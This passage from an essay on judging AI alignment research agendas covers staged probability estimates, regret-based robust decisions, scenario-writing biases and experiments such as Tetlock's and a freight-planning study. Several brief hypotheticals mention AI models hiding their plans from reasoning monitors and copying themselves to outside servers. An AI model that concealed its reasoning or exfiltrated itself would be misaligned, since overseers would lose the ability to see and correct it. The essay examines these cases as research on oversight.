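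Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk for many years, mainly objects that people don't raise the probabilities of later stages enough to reflect success at the earlier ones. Someone estimating the fifth stage has to imagine a world in which Trump has already won four times and most of the reasons for doubting him have turned out to be wrong. Yudkowsky also objects that people forget some listed stages may be unnecessary because there may be another route to the result. And they prefer middling probabilities, so anyone who wants a low answer can get one by listing more stages. *Multiple stage fallacy*, a reference page on the idea, adds that such estimates may seem especially persuasive to readers who know about the conjunction fallacy, the error of judging a detailed story more likely than one of its parts.

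These criticisms apply fairly directly to the 4% for monitoring, which came from multiplying 0.4, 0.5 and 0.2. If AI reasoning has stayed readable, one likely explanation is that developers worked to keep it that way. Those developers are also more likely to keep an expensive monitor running, perhaps with a probability of 0.7 instead of 0.5. They may have fewer other safeguards that work as well, which could raise the last number to 0.3. The result is then 8.4%, more than double the original estimate, even though the first number hasn't changed. Monitoring might also help without catching a disastrous act, for instance by producing evidence that persuades a government to intervene.

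The usual reply is that the arithmetic is correct. The probability that every step succeeds equals the probability of the first times the probability of each later step given that all earlier ones succeeded. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post complained that the name conflates the claim that people often make these mistakes with the claim that breaking an event into stages is itself a mistake. Another passed on a report that the best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study, used staged estimates all the time. A third worried more about overconfidence in flimsy models than about excessive caution.

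Yudkowsky criticized Jeff Kaufman most severely, for using about thirty steps to estimate whether cryonics, freezing people in the hope of reviving them later, would work. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), and one commenter thought the reply showed that he hadn't made the mistakes Yudkowsky described. Another doubted that anyone could properly adjust each of thirty probabilities for the success of all the earlier steps. By then Kaufman had also made a second model, which dropped the steps he thought very likely to succeed and most of the allowance for unnamed failures.

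Silver's miss is weak evidence on its own, since an event with a true probability of 2% happens one time in fifty. The gap between 25% and 74% is stronger evidence, though by then traders also knew how easily Trump was winning. Yudkowsky advises against the method entirely, which seems too strong, because a funder who doesn't look at the steps can easily miss the one that will fail. Staged estimates are most dangerous when used to rank agendas with different numbers of steps. At 0.8 per step, an agenda described in three steps gets 0.51 and one described in seven gets 0.21, even though the only difference may be that the second writer was more careful.

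Lists of alternative routes have the opposite bias. An enthusiast can name ten ways an agenda might help, give each a 10% chance, treat them as independent, and conclude there is a 65% chance that at least one works. An assessor can guard against both errors by describing all the agendas in equal detail and estimating each directly before multiplying any probabilities. If the direct and calculated estimates are far apart, at least one needs more thought.

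### Choosing without probabilities

If nobody can give defensible probabilities for futures like these, a funder could look for a robust option, one that does acceptably well in all the scenarios considered. Steven Popper (2022), in *Designing a Robust Decision–Based National Security Policy Process*, defines robustness as doing well relative to the alternatives over a wide variety of plausible futures. Popper measures this by regret, which is how much worse an option does in a given future than the best available option would have.

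In the invented example, choosing A brings a regret of 1 point in the first scenario, where B would have cut the risk by 2 points instead of 1. Choosing B brings a regret of 3 points in the second. In the third, both have zero regret because neither achieves anything, so an option with no regret may still end in disaster. The minimax regret rule selects the option whose largest regret is smallest. Here that is A, whose largest regret is 1 point, compared with 3 for B. The funder doesn't have to state any probabilities to use this rule.

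If the funder adds the future in which A raises the risk by 5 points, A's largest regret becomes 5, so the rule now selects B. It would select B even if that future had a one-in-a-million chance. When the funder weighted the futures by probability, the harmful future needed a one-in-ten chance just to make the two agendas equally good.

One reader of *Model based policy analysis under deep uncertainty*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that minimising regret can mean giving up enormous benefits, or ignoring bad outcomes that are far more likely, because of an extreme case. Analysts can remove the least plausible cases, but deciding which cases are plausible requires a judgement about probability. The post's author agreed that this is partly arbitrary but replied that there are reasonable methods for choosing which scenarios to include.

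If someone who knows nothing about the probabilities treats all the scenarios as equally likely, the result depends on how the list divides up the future. With the three written scenarios, A wins with an average of 1.67 points against B's 1. Splitting the first scenario into four versions that differ only in detail makes six entries, and B then wins by 9 points in total to 8. Minimax regret isn't affected by such near-copies, but a single extreme scenario does affect it, so with either method whoever writes the list has a lot of influence over the result.

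Dividing the money often does better than giving it all to one agenda. If the effects rise in proportion to funding, giving three-quarters to A and a quarter to B reduces the largest regret in the three scenarios from 1 to 0.75. When the harmful future is included, the best split gives three-eighths to A, and its largest regret is just under 1.9, compared with 3 for funding B alone. Popper gives a similar example, comparing four plans as the odds of a stressful scenario range from 100 to 1 against to 100 to 1 in favour. One plan is seldom the best but is second best at most of these odds, so it would be a sensible hedge. An analyst who looked for the best plan in two or three scenarios would probably have discarded it.

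### Robust decision making

Researchers at RAND developed robust decision making to do this kind of comparison across very large numbers of futures. An early demonstration, *A General, Analytic Method for Generating Robust Strategies and Narrative Scenarios*, applied it to pollution control. The procedure has four steps, which RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* presents as a cycle:

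1. The people making the decision list their possible actions, the uncertainties outside their control, the measures of success, and the causal relationships that connect them.
2. A computer runs each plan through a large set of futures, every one with different assumptions.
3. Analysts search the results for conditions under which a plan fails.
4. The decision-makers weigh the trade-offs and either adopt a plan or revise one and run it again.

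The search in the third step is called scenario discovery. Analysts start from the runs in which a plan missed its goals and look for what those runs have in common, rather than following the usual order of writing scenarios first and then testing plans in them. One common algorithm begins with a box that contains every run and repeatedly trims a thin slice from one side, choosing the slice whose removal leaves the highest share of failures inside. The scenario is a short description of the final box's edges, such as "fails when costs fall slowly and growth is below 2%".

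RAND's *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* uses a standard illustration that compares carbon taxes with subsidies for cleaner technology. The model had thirty uncertain inputs, including how quickly new technologies get cheaper and how much damage climate change does. The analysts kept only settings that reproduced fifty years of economic growth and energy use, and selected 1,611 very different futures from them. Taxes alone did best when climate damage was low and there were few barriers to adopting new technology. A combination of taxes and subsidies did best in most other cases, and where it was the worse choice, it was only slightly worse. The analysts then ran a computer search for futures that would overturn this conclusion and found none.

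The invented example is small enough to search by hand in the same way. Suppose nobody knows q, the probability of the sudden speed-up, or r, the number of points by which A raises the risk in the unwritten futures. A beats B only when q is greater than 0.175 + 0.025r. If A is harmless in those futures, q has to exceed 0.175, and if r is 5, q has to exceed 0.3. A funder can use this inequality without settling on a value for either number. According to Popper, the useful question is what someone would have to believe to prefer one plan to another, and the inequality gives the answer for A and B.

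With thirty uncertainties, nobody could find such a boundary by eye, so analysts use a computer. Experiments are needed to test whether people choose better with its help. Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues interviewed experts for *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support* (2015). The experts found computed scenarios more useful for comparing options, but found scenarios written by people easier to understand.

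### The missing model

All of this requires a model that takes a plan and a set of assumptions and returns an outcome. The carbon study had one, and the analysts could at least reject versions that didn't match the past. Alignment has no past catastrophe or near miss for a model to reproduce. A programmer could easily write a model that converts interpretability funding into a probability of survival and run it a million times, but the runs would only show the consequences of the programmer's guesses.

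The existing models have this weakness. For example, the one in *Agreements Have a Clock* assumes that safety starts with a 5% share. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* notes that people dispute the structure of catastrophic AI scenarios and the values of their key parameters, and that existing analyses are hard to use for prioritizing safeguards. The earlier attempt to add alignment agendas to a diagram of 26 parameters had difficulties for similar reasons.

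Popper thinks that the lack of a formal model doesn't have to rule out the method. Diplomats have no equations for how a rival government will react, but they have firm views about what causes what. Analysts can collect these views as explicit statements, put them into a common structure, and test the disagreements like any other uncertainty. Popper answers the objection that such a model would be improvised and possibly spurious by saying that people already argue from models of this kind, and that writing them down lets others examine them.

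This answer is good for showing which disagreements matter, but it can't produce a trustworthy d, because a computer that searches through experts' beliefs will not find a danger that none of them has thought of. Suppose half of the experts believe that penalising a model for suspicious reasoning teaches it to hide its plans, and the other half believe that it teaches the model to drop them. Analysts can run every combination of agendas under both beliefs. If the same combination ranks first under both, the funder can stop arguing about the question. If the ranking changes, the funder has a good reason to pay for an experiment that tests which belief is right.

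## Which biases enter when scenarios are written and read?

An assessor who multiplies probabilities by differences can start with biased inputs, because people choose which futures to write down and judge how likely each one is. Writers tend to leave out futures that break with the present, and readers tend to overestimate the probability of futures they have just read about.

### The surprises that writers leave out

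In a review published as an addendum to *New World Coming* (1999), a US commission found that 20 national security scenario studies extended the concerns of their day. According to the European Environment Agency, five of the studies followed Shell's method closely and six used variants of it, so the weakness wasn't limited to one technique. It also wasn't inevitable, since the commission's own main report warned of large terrorist attacks on the United States before those of September 2001.

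In 2005 Philip van Notten and colleagues compared 22 scenario studies from various fields, looking for discontinuities, or sharp breaks with past trends. Eleven had none. Of the other eleven, ten relied on discussion and intuition instead of a formal procedure, and none used a computer model. A comparison of 22 studies can't show that models cause the omission, since teams that want to explore surprises may choose another method. But the pattern is a concern for assessing agendas by running plans through thousands of computed futures, because runs that all use the same equations may contain fewer surprises than one odd story. Van Notten's thesis, *Writing on the Wall* (2005), concludes that scenario teams don't routinely consider discontinuity, even though scenarios are in theory a good way to do it.

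In a 2005 paper that the Agency summarises, Postma and Liebl argue that the standard procedure removes some surprises because teams discard combinations of events that look inconsistent. Suppose a team crosses two uncertainties, how widely companies monitor their models' reasoning and how often models conceal their plans. It might reject the combination of heavy monitoring and frequent concealment as a contradiction. Yet monitoring could cause concealment if companies keep retraining their models until the warnings stop. Postma and Liebl suggest starting with an unlikely future and asking what would have to happen to bring it about.

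Global environmental scenarios have the same weakness, which *Global Discontinuity* (2023) calls "continuity bias". In the early 2000s, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change explicitly excluded "surprise" and "disaster" scenarios from a major set. The paper offers four explanations: some modellers believe that shocks average out over time, scientists dislike speculating, participating governments have to agree on the results, and the models use equations fitted to the past. These explanations are plausible, but they come from the writers' experience, and nobody has measured how much each one matters. Google DeepMind also assumes continuity, namely that AI abilities will grow without large jumps, but it states this assumption openly.

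Surprises often enter scenarios only after they have happened. *The value of mass produced Covid 19 scenarios* (Crawford and Wright, 2022) reviewed a large sample of scenarios written in the first six months of the pandemic. Shell's *Five years on from COVID-19* (2025) describes a new scenario, Surge, in which generative AI helps to drive economic growth. Surge appeared more than two years after ChatGPT had made the technology famous. Updating scenarios like this is sensible, but readers may mistake it for foresight.

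The omission isn't universal. Reports and war games had repeatedly warned of a pandemic before 2020, as Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020) points out, yet many governments were unprepared. Scenario writers can also focus too heavily on one dramatic future. *The Rise of the Futurists* (Montgomery and Nelson, 2020) cites Nancy Kanwisher's figure that 90% of RAND's nuclear war scenarios in 1960 assumed a surprise attack on the United States, which was very unlikely. Kanwisher argues that planning for such an attack put weapons on hair-trigger alert and so made accidental war more likely. A field that wrote nearly all its scenarios about one kind of AI takeover could make a similar mistake.

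Montgomery and Nelson want writers to rewrite the future as little as possible, and they object to scenarios that need machine-learning methods nobody has yet invented. This rule would exclude some implausible scenarios, but it would also bring back the continuity bias. A writer who followed it in 2020 would have had to leave out today's reasoning models, because developers had not yet worked out how to train them. Chain-of-thought monitoring depends on those models, so it would have seemed to have nothing to monitor.

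No procedure can remove the problem completely. Treasurers Roundtable's *Strategic Foresight* (2021) quotes the economist Thomas Schelling, who said that a person cannot "draw up a list of things that would never occur to him".

### When supporters write the scenarios

An agenda's supporters often write its scenarios, since they know the research best and care most about explaining it. They are likely to overestimate its value even if they are all honest.

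Suppose an agenda would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 2 percentage points. Researchers who look into it make estimates that are normally distributed around the true value, with a standard deviation of 2 points. Only those whose estimate is above 3 points decide to work on it. About 31% of them join, and their average estimate is 4.3 points, more than twice the true value. The other 69% average about 1 point. A funder who averaged everyone's estimates would get the right answer, but the researchers who didn't join have little reason to write about the agenda.

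Supporters may also judge evidence unevenly once they have joined. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about twenty years scoring political experts' forecasts. According to LeCompte's *Expert Political Judgment*, a review of Tetlock's 2005 book of the same name, the experts examined information that contradicted their views more strictly than information that confirmed them. Institutions can bias judgment in a similar way. A survey of 36 studies of the future security environment, described by the Naval Submarine League, lists institutional bias among the reasons to treat such studies cautiously, and its compilers used a balanced mix of sources to reduce this bias.

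It is reasonable to suspect that supporters' scenarios about alignment agendas are too favourable, but nobody seems to have measured how much this selection distorts them. Researchers could measure it by asking supporters, critics and outsiders to write scenarios for the same agenda and comparing the benefits they describe.

### Why detail makes a story feel likelier

A story becomes less probable each time its writer adds an event that isn't certain, but readers often feel that it becomes more probable. For example, "The company keeps its monitor running" sounds hopeful, while "The monitor catches a model copying itself to an outside server, and the company, badly shaken, keeps it running" sounds like something that could happen. Rating the second as more likely than the first is the conjunction fallacy.

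Professional forecasters make this mistake too. For their 1983 paper on the fallacy, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people, many of whom used scenarios in their work, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would then suspend relations. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and more than three times as high, 0.47%, for the suspension with an invasion, although adding an event should have lowered the probability.

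Each forecaster saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves. The invasion probably gave the second group a reason for the break that the first group hadn't thought of, so the experiment doesn't show whether the second group guessed too high or the first too low.

People make this error less often when they estimate counts instead of percentages. In the same paper, Tversky and Kahneman asked students about a health survey of men. When the students estimated percentages, 65% gave a higher figure for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men who had had a heart attack at any age. When they estimated how many out of 100 men fitted each description, only 25% made the error. An assessor of alignment agendas has no comparable set of futures to count.

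Vividness can make a scenario seem more likely even without extra events. Kahneman and Tversky's "simulation heuristic" is the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind as a story. Before the 1976 US presidential election, John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Those who had imagined a Carter victory then thought it more likely than the others did.

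Explaining an event also makes it seem more likely. In 1977 Lee Ross and colleagues gave people a psychiatric patient's case history and asked them to explain something the patient later did, such as committing suicide or running for political office. The experimenters then admitted that they had invented the event and knew nothing about the patient's later life. People still rated the event they had explained as more likely than events they hadn't. Scenario writers may spend months explaining how one event led to another, so they are probably even more exposed to this effect than their readers. The AI Futures Project acknowledges the simulation heuristic in a footnote to its essay on scenario scrutiny.

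Frightening scenarios can also cause what Montgomery and Nelson call "probability neglect", in which fear makes people treat something that could happen as something that probably will. Planners may anchor on one scenario, basing later estimates on it and adjusting too little, even when they have several. Many alignment scenarios end with everyone dead, so both problems are relevant, although Montgomery and Nelson don't measure either one for AI scenarios.

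In 1994 Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a more general account, called support theory. They argued that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different numbers. Each description has some support, s, which is how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of A, as against B, is:

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Splitting an event into specific possibilities usually increases its total support, because people remember cases they had overlooked and consider each one separately. Suppose a reader gives "an AI catastrophe" a support of 2 and "no AI catastrophe" a support of 8, which makes the catastrophe 20% likely. A writer then splits the catastrophe into an AI takeover, an engineered pandemic and an accidental war, and the reader gives these 1.5, 1 and 1. If "no AI catastrophe" stays at 8, the catastrophe is now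 3.5/11.5, or about 30% likely, although the reader has learned no new facts about AI. A supporter who lists many separate ways an agenda could succeed makes its success seem more likely in the same way.

People give too little probability to possibilities that nobody mentions. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start, with a branch for "all other problems". People who saw the full diagram gave that branch about 8%. Another group saw the diagram without several of its main branches. The missing causes should have raised "all other problems" to about 47%, but this group gave it only 14%. The funder in the invented example left 10% for futures nobody had written, which may be far too low for the same reason.

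### Tetlock's scenario experiment

Scenario consultants have long claimed that their exercises cure overconfidence by making people imagine a wider range of futures. Tetlock's 2005 book reports a test of this claim in which political experts worked through scenarios about whether Canada would break up and the future of Japan's economy.

Bryan Caplan reports in a summary for Econlib that each expert's probabilities added up to about 100% before the exercise. The experts then explored increasingly specific stories. In one, Quebec secedes and the rest of Canada fragments, with the Maritime provinces trying to stay with Ontario while Alberta considers joining the United States. Afterwards, every outcome seemed more likely, and the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158%. According to Tetlock, the images were so vivid and the plots so believable that people found it hard to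 keep the other possibilities in mind.

LeCompte reports that the inflation was greater for scenarios of change than for scenarios in which things stayed the same, and that more detail made it worse. It was also greater for specialists than for well-informed people from other fields.

The experts' style of thinking also mattered. Tetlock ranked them on a scale from "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea, to "foxes", who draw on many ideas and readily criticise their own. Foxes are usually better forecasters, but in this exercise they did worse, and foxes who specialised in the country concerned did worst of all. Foxes seriously considered each of the strange stories that hedgehogs dismissed. This result is awkward for alignment research, which needs open-minded specialists to think about very strange futures.

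Tetlock also showed the experts that their probabilities added up to more than 100%. Hedgehogs mostly returned to their original probabilities, while foxes kept more of what the exercise had taught them and moved towards the relative probabilities they had given the scenarios. When Tetlock asked experts to imagine alternative versions of past events, their probabilities again added up to much more than 100%, and foxes again made the larger error. Exercises about what people had known at the time did bring the experts' memories of their own forecasts closer to what they had said.

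The evidence that the exercise made forecasts less accurate is weaker. Caplan says that experts raised their probabilities for events that didn't happen, but LeCompte describes the evidence on accuracy as limited. Because Canada stayed together, any exercise that made a break-up seem likelier would look bad. But Quebec's voters rejected sovereignty by only about 50.6% to 49.4% in the 1995 referendum. If fewer than one voter in a hundred had switched sides, the experts' raised probabilities might have looked accurate. By contrast, the 158% figure would be wrong whatever had happened to Canada.

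### Why dividing by 1.58 isn't enough

Dividing every probability by 1.58 makes them add up to 100% again, but it corrects the individual probabilities only if the exercise inflated them all by the same factor. The invented numbers below show what happens if it didn't.

| Outcome for Canada | Before the exercise | After the exercise | After dividing by 1.58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No major change | 70% | 70% | 44% |
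| A looser federation | 15% | 28% | 18% |
| Quebec leaves, the rest stays together | 10% | 32% | 20% |
| The whole country breaks up | 5% | 28% | 18% |
| Total | 100% | 158% | 100% |

The probabilities in the last column are coherent, but the probability of no major change has fallen from 70% to 44%, and that of a complete break-up has more than tripled, even though there was no news from Canada. If no major change occurs, the sum of squared errors, a standard penalty for forecasts, rises from 0.125 to about 0.41.

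Suppose the exercise multiplies each original probability p by its own factor k. Dividing the results by their total, so that they sum to 1, leaves the ratio between two outcomes at (k₁/k₂) × (p₁/p₂). This equals the original ratio only if k₁ and k₂ are equal. Tetlock found that they weren't, because change gained more than stability. An assessor would need to know each factor separately to correct for it.

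An error of this kind can change which agenda a funder chooses. In the earlier invented example, agenda A was better than agenda B only if the sudden speed-up had a probability above 0.175. Suppose a funder starts with 0.55 for gradual progress, 0.15 for the speed-up, 0.2 for a catastrophe that comes too soon and 0.1 for everything else. B leads by 1.25 points to 1.15. The funder then reads detailed stories that make the speed-up seem twice as likely and raise the early catastrophe to 0.3. The total is now 1.25. Dividing by it makes the probabilities sum to 1 again, with 0.24 for the speed-up and 0.44 for gradual progress, but A now leads by 1.40 points to 1.12 because of how the stories were told.

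Training can teach people to check their sums. Forecasters in one large project received less than an hour of training a year, and Collins notes in *Better forecasting* that the version on scenarios told them that the probabilities of all options must add to 100%. Checking the sum would have caught the 158%, but it wouldn't catch the errors in the last column of the table.

### The reply that scenarios are about plausibility

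Many scenario planners would say that Tetlock asked the wrong question, because they judge whether scenarios are plausible and don't assign probabilities. Derbyshire defends this approach in *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning*, drawing on the economist G. L. S. Shackle. Shackle proposed asking how surprised someone would be if an event happened. Several incompatible futures can all be entirely unsurprising, and adding another doesn't make the rest more surprising, so the degrees of surprise don't need to sum to a fixed total, as probabilities do.

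Treasurers Roundtable's slides also describe scenarios as neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive. Probabilities for overlapping events can properly add up to more than 100%, as with a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and a 60% chance of wind. But this doesn't excuse Tetlock's experts. Their probabilities for the same outcomes had added up to about 100% before the exercise, which suggests that they understood the outcomes as mutually exclusive.

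Plausibility is enough for some purposes, such as ARC's failure stories, but not for a funder who must choose between agendas A and B. Even a funder who refuses to give the speed-up a probability has to act as if that probability were above or below 0.175. When a writer leaves out probabilities, readers supply their own, and vivid detail distorts those judgements.

Climate researchers have argued for years about whether to attach probabilities to scenarios. A 2007 report by Parson and colleagues, as summarised by the European Environment Agency, found probabilities more useful when the scenarios differ in a few measurable quantities and have many different users, and less useful when they are rich stories for a small group whom the writers know. Widely read AI scenarios are rich stories, which counts against adding probabilities, but they also have a very large audience, which counts in favour.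 *A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2021) proposes creating plausible futures and then judging how likely each one is. That seems right for funding decisions, provided that the people who judge the probabilities haven't recently been immersed in one of the stories.

### The reply that abstract arguments are no better

The AI Futures Project defends scenarios differently, claiming that abstract arguments also hide errors and leave people more confused than scenarios do. Its discovery about verification technology shows that writing a scenario can expose a hidden error, but the group gives no data comparing scenarios with abstract arguments.

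Support theory gives the defence some backing, because people can also underestimate the probability of an event described only by a vague label. Tversky and Koehler asked students about causes of death in the United States. One group put the chance that a death was from natural causes at 58%. Another group judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their probabilities added up to 73%. The true figure was above 90%, so the added detail made the estimate more accurate. For unnatural causes, the estimate was 32% as a single category and 53% when split into accidents, homicides and other unnatural causes. The true figure was below 10%, so in this case the added detail made the estimate much less accurate.

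Paul Schoemaker suggested in 1993 that planners could deliberately use the conjunction fallacy to counter people's tendency to neglect futures they find hard to imagine. A detailed story would make a neglected future feel more likely. But the two errors cancel only if they are the same size. If a funder puts a scenario's probability at 1% when it should be 5%, a story that raises the estimate to 20% leaves the funder further from the truth than before.

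The defence therefore supports using scenarios to find missing steps more than it supports using them to estimate probabilities. A writer who describes a company shutting down a monitor to meet a launch date has found a real weakness in the agenda's theory of impact, however likely the shutdown is, and an abstract argument might well have missed it. But the same detail makes the shutdown feel more likely, and a reader who has seen only that story will probably underestimate the chance that the company leaves the monitor on.

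## Do scenario exercises improve judgement or only change confidence?

Scenario planners usually supply several stories because a single vivid one can easily mislead a reader. They hope this reduces overconfidence and improves decisions. Researchers have tested for both effects, but they have rarely been able to check which decisions were right.

### Two experiments that seem to disagree

In Schoemaker's 1993 experiments, MBA students chose business quantities to forecast, such as a profit margin or market share. They gave a range they were 90% sure would contain the true figure, worked through the steps of building scenarios, and then gave a new range. The new ranges were wider, so the exercise appeared to reduce overconfidence.

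Kuhn and Sniezek's *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting* (1996) seemed to find the opposite. The 186 participants read one scenario, two scenarios or none, then forecast things such as world population and the murder rate in Chicago over the next fifty years. People who had read any scenario were more confident in their forecasts than people who had read none. Reading two conflicting scenarios didn't make them any less confident than reading one.

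Differences between the studies could explain this. Unlike Kuhn and Sniezek, Schoemaker had no control group, so it's unclear how much of the widening came from the scenarios. Students who answer the same question twice may widen their range because they have had longer to think, or because they can guess what the experimenter hopes to see. Schoemaker's students were also more familiar with their subject than Kuhn and Sniezek's psychology undergraduates were with murder in Chicago.

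*Scenario Planning Effectiveness, Creativity and the Shipping Industry* (Gökmen, 2022) reviews 21 studies, and its descriptions point to another difference between them. Schoemaker's students built their own scenarios, while Kuhn and Sniezek handed out ready-made ones. Building a scenario may make people look for ways their forecast could be wrong. Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues summarise some older evidence that this helps. In one experiment, people who listed reasons for and against their own answer were less overconfident than people who listed none, but a second experiment didn't reproduce the effect. Reasons against an answer affected confidence more than reasons for it. If that applies to scenarios, a supporter of an agenda will learn less about its weaknesses from writing a success story than from writing a failure story.

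The two experiments may not conflict, because a confidence rating and a range measure different things. Kuhn and Sniezek recorded both, and found that reading any scenario raised people's confidence ratings, but their uncertainty varied with the number and type of scenarios they had read. Someone assessing an agenda could, without contradiction, say they understand it much better and also widen their estimate of its chance of success from 5–10% to 2–20%.

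Widening a forecast range doesn't always improve it. Suppose a student's forecasting errors follow a normal distribution, and the student's 90% range is half as wide as it should be. It will contain the true figure only 59% of the time. If a scenario exercise makes the range 50% wider, that rises to 78%, which is an improvement. If the exercise makes it four times as wide, the range will contain the true figure 99.9% of the time, and the student is far too cautious. An experimenter who records only the change in width can't tell whether the exercise improved the range or made it too wide.

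### Freight experts and thirty-year investments

The closest thing to an experiment on alignment agendas is a study in freight transport. For *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (2014), Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues ran three workshops at US transport agencies, where experts judged real investments in highways, railways and ports over a thirty-year horizon. The participants included chief executives, transport managers and government planners. The agencies had picked them for their knowledge and told them their views would inform actual plans.

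A few days before the workshop, each expert said whether the agency should make each investment, and how sure they were. The researchers then split the experts from each type of employer at random among three or four scenarios, so that every group had a similar mix. Each expert read a brochure about one scenario, watched a video about it and discussed it in a group of 10 to 15. Members of the group then divided 100 points among the investments according to how useful each would be in that scenario, and vetoed one to three as wasteful. They answered the original questions again before lunch. In the afternoon all the groups met, watched the other videos and compared their votes, and everyone answered a third time.

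Experts at a state department of transportation changed 55% of their judgements between the first and last questionnaires, and experts at an ocean port changed 69%. But average confidence at the port barely changed, from 0.811 to 0.814 on a scale where 0.5 is a coin toss and 1 is certainty. The spread of confidence at the state department didn't change significantly, although the number of recommendations to invest fell from 274 to 249 out of 343.

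These results are compatible with Tetlock's experiment, in which experts' probabilities added up to far more than 100% after a scenario exercise. Phadnis and colleagues asked about one recommendation at a time, so their experts did not give a set of probabilities that should add up to 100%. Nobody knows whether 0.81 was the right level of confidence, because it will take decades to see how the investments turn out.

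Schoemaker had suggested that the conjunction fallacy might explain the wider ranges. In *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2023) argued that the evidence is turning against this explanation, since neither the freight study nor their own experiment had replicated the 1993 result. Schoemaker objected that they had misrepresented the freight study as reporting the opposite of his findings. Derbyshire and colleagues replied that they had claimed only a failure to replicate, and that the 1993 paper left out details needed for a fair comparison. Schoemaker has a point about the freight study, which measured confidence in a yes-or-no recommendation. Someone can remain just as sure that a port needs a new rail line while becoming much less sure how much freight it will carry.

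### How the assigned scenario affected the verdict

The morning session bears more directly on repeatability. The table covers judgements at the ocean port that changed after experts had worked with a single scenario. "More favourable" includes becoming surer of a yes or less sure of a no.

| How the expert's group rated the investment | Changed judgements | More favourable | Less favourable |
|---|---|---|---|
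| Useful in their scenario | 62 | 39 (62.9%) | 23 (37.1%) |
| Neither | 156 | 75 (48.1%) | 81 (51.9%) |
| Wasteful in their scenario | 70 | 22 (31.4%) | 48 (68.6%) |
| All | 288 | 136 (47.2%) | 152 (52.8%) |

The questionnaire asked whether the agency should make the investment, not whether it would be a good idea in the assigned scenario. An expert might reasonably change their answer after learning of a use for a rail line that they hadn't considered. But because the researchers assigned the scenarios at random, an ideal group of judges would not have leaned towards investments that suited their scenario, whereas these experts' answers depended partly on the scenario they were given.

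This effect is less certain than it looks in the table. The experts' own votes determined which investments counted as useful, so someone who came to like a rail line during the discussion would both give it points and recommend it. Phadnis and colleagues acknowledge that the cut-offs for "useful" and "wasteful" were somewhat arbitrary, although other cut-offs gave similar results. They also report that a gap as large as that between 62.9% and 47.2% would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times, but recalculating from the printed counts gives about once in a hundred. The gap between useful and wasteful investments is better supported, though many of the judgements came from the same people and so weren't independent.

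Each scenario also had only one discussion group, so the effect of the scenario can't be separated from the influence of, say, a persuasive port manager in that group. This hardly matters for repeatability, because either way the experts' advice would have depended on which group they were in. But it matters for anyone trying to fix the problem, because giving every team the same scenarios would remove disagreement caused by the scenarios but not disagreement caused by who was in each group.

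The counts also allow a rough estimate of how much the choice of scenario adds to disagreement between experts. Suppose two experts independently change their minds about the same investment. If the investment is useful in one expert's scenario and wasteful in the other's, they move in opposite directions 55% of the time. If they share a scenario, they still do so 43% to 47% of the time. Having different scenarios therefore added roughly ten percentage points to disagreement that was already considerable. Moving in opposite directions is a milder disagreement than reaching opposite verdicts, since one expert may only go from a confident yes to a hesitant one.

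In the invented example of two agendas, reviewers who spent a morning on the sudden speed-up would probably shift towards A, and those who spent it on gradual progress towards B. Hearing from each other in the afternoon might bring their views closer, but the figures in the table date from before the freight experts had heard from each other.

Scenarios had the least effect on people who were already certain. At both the state department and the port, experts changed only about 36% of the judgements they had started with the highest confidence in. At the state department, they changed nearly 70% of the rest. Part of this gap comes from how change was measured, because someone who is certain that an investment is good can't become more favourable to it. The experts may also have dismissed scenarios that conflicted with their beliefs. Either way, a workshop on alignment agendas would probably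 change the minds of undecided funders more than those of committed researchers.

### Flexible and robust choices

The third freight workshop tested what people choose after seeing several scenarios. At a federal agency, 27 experts considered 13 types of infrastructure, such as border crossings and ocean ports, and picked one of four ways to invest in each. The options ranged from carrying out specific projects, the least flexible, to allocating money to that type of infrastructure, the most flexible. Support for the least flexible option fell from 65.2% before the workshop to 50.1% after. Support for the second most flexible option nearly doubled, from 12.3% to 23.1%.

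A funder could do something similar by committing money to monitoring research in general and deciding later which techniques to support. But a laboratory can't hire people with money that a funder hasn't promised it. The freight experts may have been cautious about flexibility for similar reasons. Half of their final choices still favoured specific projects, perhaps because American infrastructure was so poor that some work seemed urgent in any future.

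None of the three workshops had a control group, because the agencies wanted advice from everyone they had invited. This weakens the result on flexibility in particular. The questionnaire identified the more flexible options, and the experts had just discussed which investments held up across the scenarios, so some may have given the answer they thought the organisers wanted. Experts who had spent the day discussing infrastructure without scenarios might have moved in the same direction.

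*Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (Gong, Lempert and colleagues, 2017) made a better comparison. Participants were asked to recommend a fishery management strategy that had to meet several objectives under great uncertainty. Everyone used a computer tool to explore a large set of options, but one version presented scenarios and the other forecasts. Both groups explored the options in similar ways. The scenario group then chose robust strategies significantly more often, apparently mainly because they paid more attention to the worst futures.

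This is good evidence that scenarios can change decisions, because the comparison group had the same task and similar options. But paying more attention to the worst case only sometimes improves a decision. It helps people who would otherwise have ignored a serious danger, but it can also lead people to reject a good option because of a remote risk, as happened with agenda A under the minimax regret rule. The fishery study also relied on a kind of computer tool that alignment research lacks.

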